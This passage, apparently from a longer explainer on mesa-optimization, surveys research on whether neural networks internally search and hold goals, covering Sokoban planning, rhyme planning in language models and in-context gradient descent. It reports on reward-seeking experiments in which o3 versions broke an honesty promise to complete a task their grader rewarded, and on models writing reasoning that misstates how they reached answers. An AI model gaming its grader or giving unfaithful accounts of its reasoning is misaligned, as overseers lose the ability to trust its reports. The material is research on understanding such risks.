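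The opposing argument is that the harm comes from what a model does. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked Mikulik's group why it matters whether a model is searching internally, since the argument for risk requires only a model whose abilities carry over to new situations while its objective doesn't. Mikulik, who largely agreed, considers the main claim of the 2019 paper to be that a model's own goals can differ from the reward it was trained on, and thinks this holds even if models are not well described as optimizers.

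That still leaves the question of what a model's goals are. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a mesa-optimizer uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Every system has a behavioural objective, but it can be accurate and still useless. For example, a brick's could assign 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to anything else.

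Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with both ways of attributing goals. Behavioural definitions, such as the one by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, measure how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a goal. But if a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so its behaviour is no evidence about whether it wants cheese. It is also unclear how specific the goal is, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food.

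Structural definitions look for the goal inside the system, but very different internals can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against inspection in general, because raw weights are an unpromising place to look and, as they acknowledge, the classifier may be at fault. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a particular formal model fits a system.

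Rajcic and Søgaard also say that both approaches assume "that goals are enumerable". Their claim is about goals, whereas Demski's clause is about options, but a continuous range of possible goals need not cause trouble either. Suppose we don't know the adjuster's target. We see it raise the setting by 0.055 when the room is at 15.5 degrees and by 0.03 when it is at 18. The correction shrinks by 0.01 per degree, so it would reach zero at 21. We have found one target in a continuous range without listing the others. We can't tell from these readings whether the adjuster controls the temperature of the room or only that of the thermometer, but putting a candle next to the thermometer would help settle that.

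Goals can be hard to attribute even when every option can be listed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put a language model in a small grid where it could only move up, down, left or right, and compared its moves with optimal ones. In one version, the grid contained a key that had no use. The model reached its goal in 98.9 percent of runs but picked up the key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Getting the key may have been one of the model's goals, or the model may have treated the key as a means of opening something. Arghal and colleagues argue that behavioural tests need support from evidence about a model's internal representations, partly because a model with the wrong goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals.

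Behavioural tests can also change what a model believes and measure how its behaviour shifts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test whether models act on what they think is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

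Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Under the definition Højmark and colleagues use, a reward-seeking model must represent its grader internally, but they infer this from the change in behaviour and do not locate the representation. Neither the definition nor the test requires the model to search, and neither depends on whether its options can be listed.

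## Evidence of search inside trained networks

Other researchers have looked directly for search inside trained networks. A neural network computes with activations, the numbers that its units pass to one another. These are mathematically continuous, but a network can still use them to represent separate options. For example, if it had to choose between two heater settings, it could hold one activation for each and use the setting with the larger activation. To test whether a network works like this, researchers have to check whether it holds several options at once, whether it compares them, and whether anything inside it represents the goal.

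### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The network learned from rewards alone, without being given a planning routine or a model of the game. It updates its internal state three times before each move, and each of its three layers has 32 activations for every square of the grid.

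Bush and colleagues suspected that these activations stored plans. For each square, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from the square's 32 activations in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if ever. They scored the probe with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and has a perfect score of 1. In the middle layer, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe given only what was on the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. A similar probe for the player's own steps scored about 0.82 in the same layer.

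A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The network normally takes the short route. The edit moved the activations on the short route towards the probe's pattern for "never", and those at the start of the long route towards its pattern for the correct direction. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using the patterns of untrained probes.

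| Successful edits | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans also improve when the network has more time to compute. When the researchers kept the player still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the plans predicted the player's later actions more accurately. This extra time began to help the network solve more levels during the same period of training in which the plans became readable.

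The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct, because it comes from individual examples. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. This would have blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. Over the next few updates, the plan changed to a longer but workable route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how such plans form by examining the weights and activations of another network of the same design, trained on 10-by-10 boards. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square, and 59 of them store paths. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent.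 Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

Paths begin next to the boxes and the targets and grow from both ends, a few squares per update. If a path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few squares, so another path can replace it. Strengthening the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, far larger than any it had trained on.

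Taufeeque and colleagues also built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one down then right, the other right then down. At first, both routes were active at nearly the same strength. Within two steps, the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

A simplified calculation shows how this kind of competition works. Suppose the two routes start with strengths of 0.52 and 0.48, and each update adds half the difference between them to the stronger and subtracts the same amount from the weaker. The difference doubles every time, from 0.04 to 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. After four updates, the strengths are 0.82 and 0.18.

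The network's activations follow a single path through a continuous space, in which each state depends on the one before, much as in a controller. The same computation can also be described as a choice between two candidate plans, where the rejected plan never affects the board. Both descriptions are correct, so the network here both picks among separate options and steers through a continuum. It also works without a complete list of plans, by extending and joining partial routes, somewhat as A* does.

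It is harder to say whether the network represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strengths in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good each move is, and conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. But the strengths don't reflect path length, even though training penalized the network 0.1 points per step. The network prefers short routes because they usually connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The goal therefore seems to be partly in the connections that start paths at the targets and partly in how fast paths grow. This is a looser representation than the explicit objective in the 2019 definition, though there is strong evidence that the network represents candidates and chooses between them.

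Plans may also be unusually easy to find in Sokoban, because the network's activations are laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Rhymes prepared in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents possible rhymes before it begins a line of verse, even though it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations associated with both "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break. When the researchers suppressed those for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes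 the middle of the line as well as the end. In a sample of 25 poems, they added activations for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the added word 70 percent of the time, even where it didn't rhyme.

These are discrete candidates, and the model held both at once, though it may not have compared them. The switch to "habit" is what we would expect if the two words were competing, but the experiment did not reveal a step that scores one against the other. The activations that led to both words represented the sound of the rhyme, which is more like a condition to meet than a goal that ranks lines. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems, though their method may have missed some.

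Outsiders could not repeat the experiment because the model is closed, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, developed a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with each word and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at one position, the end of a new first line.

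In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. In one example, a line that began "Soaring above" originally ended "where true joy will sing", but ended "bathed in a golden light" when the activations were changed to favour the sound of "light". Maar and colleagues also checked whether the earlier words in the second line had prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict.

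This test shows that a model has information about the coming rhyme, but that information could be a sound rather than a set of candidate words. For most models, the change worked best when made at the last word of the first line, which already carries the rhyme's sound. A model could look back at "fright" whenever it needs a rhyme, without holding "night" beforehand.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested which positions influence a model's choice of rhyme by replacing the activations at one position with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing them at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, the same replacement almost never changed the rhyme, even though a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line. The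 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with results between 40 and 90 percent, but the contrast with the other models is clear.

Results for smaller models depend on what counts as a plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot poem to Gemma-2-2B and found no evidence of planning, because activations for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" should write "an" instead of "a" before it. They found that this ability grows with size in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but even the large ones seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

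### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Sokoban moves and English words can both be listed. Other researchers have studied whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can optimize over numbers that vary continuously. In these studies, the networks solve a small problem from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights.

The heater can provide such a problem. At a fraction p of full power, it warms the room by 22p degrees. Suppose the prompt gives a rise of 11 degrees for p = 0.5 and of 22 degrees for p = 1, and the network must predict the rise for p = 0.25. The prompt doesn't include the factor 22. Gradient descent would start with an estimate w = 0 and repeatedly adjust it to reduce the average squared error on the two examples. With a step size of 1 (and the error halved, as is usual), each step adds 0.625 × (22 − w) to w, which gives 13.75,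 18.9, 20.8 and so on. The predicted rise for p = 0.25 goes from 0 to 3.4, 4.7 and 5.2 degrees, approaching the correct 5.5.

A transformer can make the first of these predictions without ever computing w. The prediction is

(11 × 0.5 × 0.25 + 22 × 1 × 0.25)/2 = 3.4,

which is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. Attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of a prompt, computes weighted sums of much the same kind. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proved that a transformer can compute the prediction that one step of gradient descent would give.

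*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) described how the network could take further steps. After the first step, it can subtract its predictions from the known answers, leaving remainders of 4.125 and 8.25. The next layer can then treat these remainders as the answers in a new problem, so the examples change from layer to layer while the network's weights stay the same.

Researchers dispute whether trained transformers use gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses both the slope and how quickly it changes. In the heater problem, this means dividing the first step, 13.75, by 0.625, which gives exactly 22. With many unknown factors, the exact calculation requires inverting a matrix, which *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step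 Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) considers computationally demanding for a transformer. But gradient descent needs more steps, and so more layers, when the inputs vary more unevenly in different directions.

Who is right makes little difference to the question of enumerability, because both methods improve an estimate that can take any value, and neither lists or compares alternatives. The squared error determines how the estimate is updated, but no activation has to store that error. A few such steps would barely count as search by Vendrov's standard. Wentworth's standard requires generality, and a network that can only fit straight lines would probably fail it. The results show that continuous activations can support an optimization with no separate options, just as they support a choice between two routes in Sokoban. But they come from linear regression problems, so they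 don't show that a language model optimizes this way when it writes a poem or a program.

### Alternatives in written reasoning

In most of this work, a transformer carries out the steps of gradient descent internally. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the network instead writes out its estimates of the unknown factors and improves them over several steps. In the heater problem, the output would be successive estimates of w. Each estimate replaces the one before, so they aren't competing options, even though they are all visible.

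Language models that write out their reasoning sometimes appear to consider alternatives. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which sometimes corrects its own mistakes as it reasons. If a model writes down one approach, finds a fault and switches to another, the text contains both the candidates and the comparison. The candidates are also discrete, because text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

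But the text may not show how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which models that researchers had biased towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. They take this as evidence of hidden planning, because the model must have had the answer before it wrote the reasoning. Any alternatives it considered in that reasoning would then have made no difference to the answer. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, they found one internal pathway estimating the total and another working out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

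Finding alternatives in the text, like a successful probe, therefore doesn't show that the model uses what was found. To test that, we would still have to edit or remove one of the alternatives and see whether the answer changes.

### What good performance requires

All of these studies examine particular networks. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead proves that any agent that performs well on certain tasks must contain certain information. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this kind of result back to a 1970 theorem that a good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Nayebi points out a weakness in that theorem. If the task is easy enough, an agent may do well by always giving the same response.

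Nayebi's proof turns predictions into bets. Suppose that an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and the agent has to bet for or against it. Betting for it wins 80 percent of the time. If the agent instead bets against it with probability w, it wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w. Its regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses, is

0.6w/0.8 = 0.75w.

An average regret of 3 percent on such bets therefore means the agent makes the wrong bet only 4 percent of the time. To do this on many different bets, it needs information that predicts the results of its actions.

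The same reasoning shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose a thermometer reads 19 degrees. The temperature has an 80 percent chance of falling if someone has just opened a window, and an 80 percent chance of rising if the heater has just come on. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it bets the same way in both, and its regret across the two averages 37.5 percent however it bets. An agent with lower average regret must remember something that distinguishes the two cases.

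How much the agent needs to know depends on the tasks. If it only has to bet on whether an event will happen, it should make the same bet whether the chance is 60 or 90 percent, so it doesn't need to tell these chances apart. It does need to if it has to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. Nayebi shows how to recover an approximate model of a fully observable environment from the agent's choices. The model becomes more accurate as the tasks involve more repetitions. If the tasks only require looking one step ahead, the agent may not need an accurate model.

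None of this shows that the agent searches. The theorems limit which situations an agent's memory can treat as the same, but they don't specify how the agent gets from its memory to a decision. The solver contains the formula for T(u), so a device built around it could win any bet on the temperature at a given setting without trying other settings. A large enough lookup table could do equally well. The theorems also don't address continuous options, since they assume finitely many actions and observations.

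A search could use a model of the environment, so finding one inside a network is a reason to look for search, but showing that the network searches requires separate evidence. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found part of such a model in the connections that extend paths from square to square. The evidence that the network selects between plans came from a different experiment, the one with two equally good routes.
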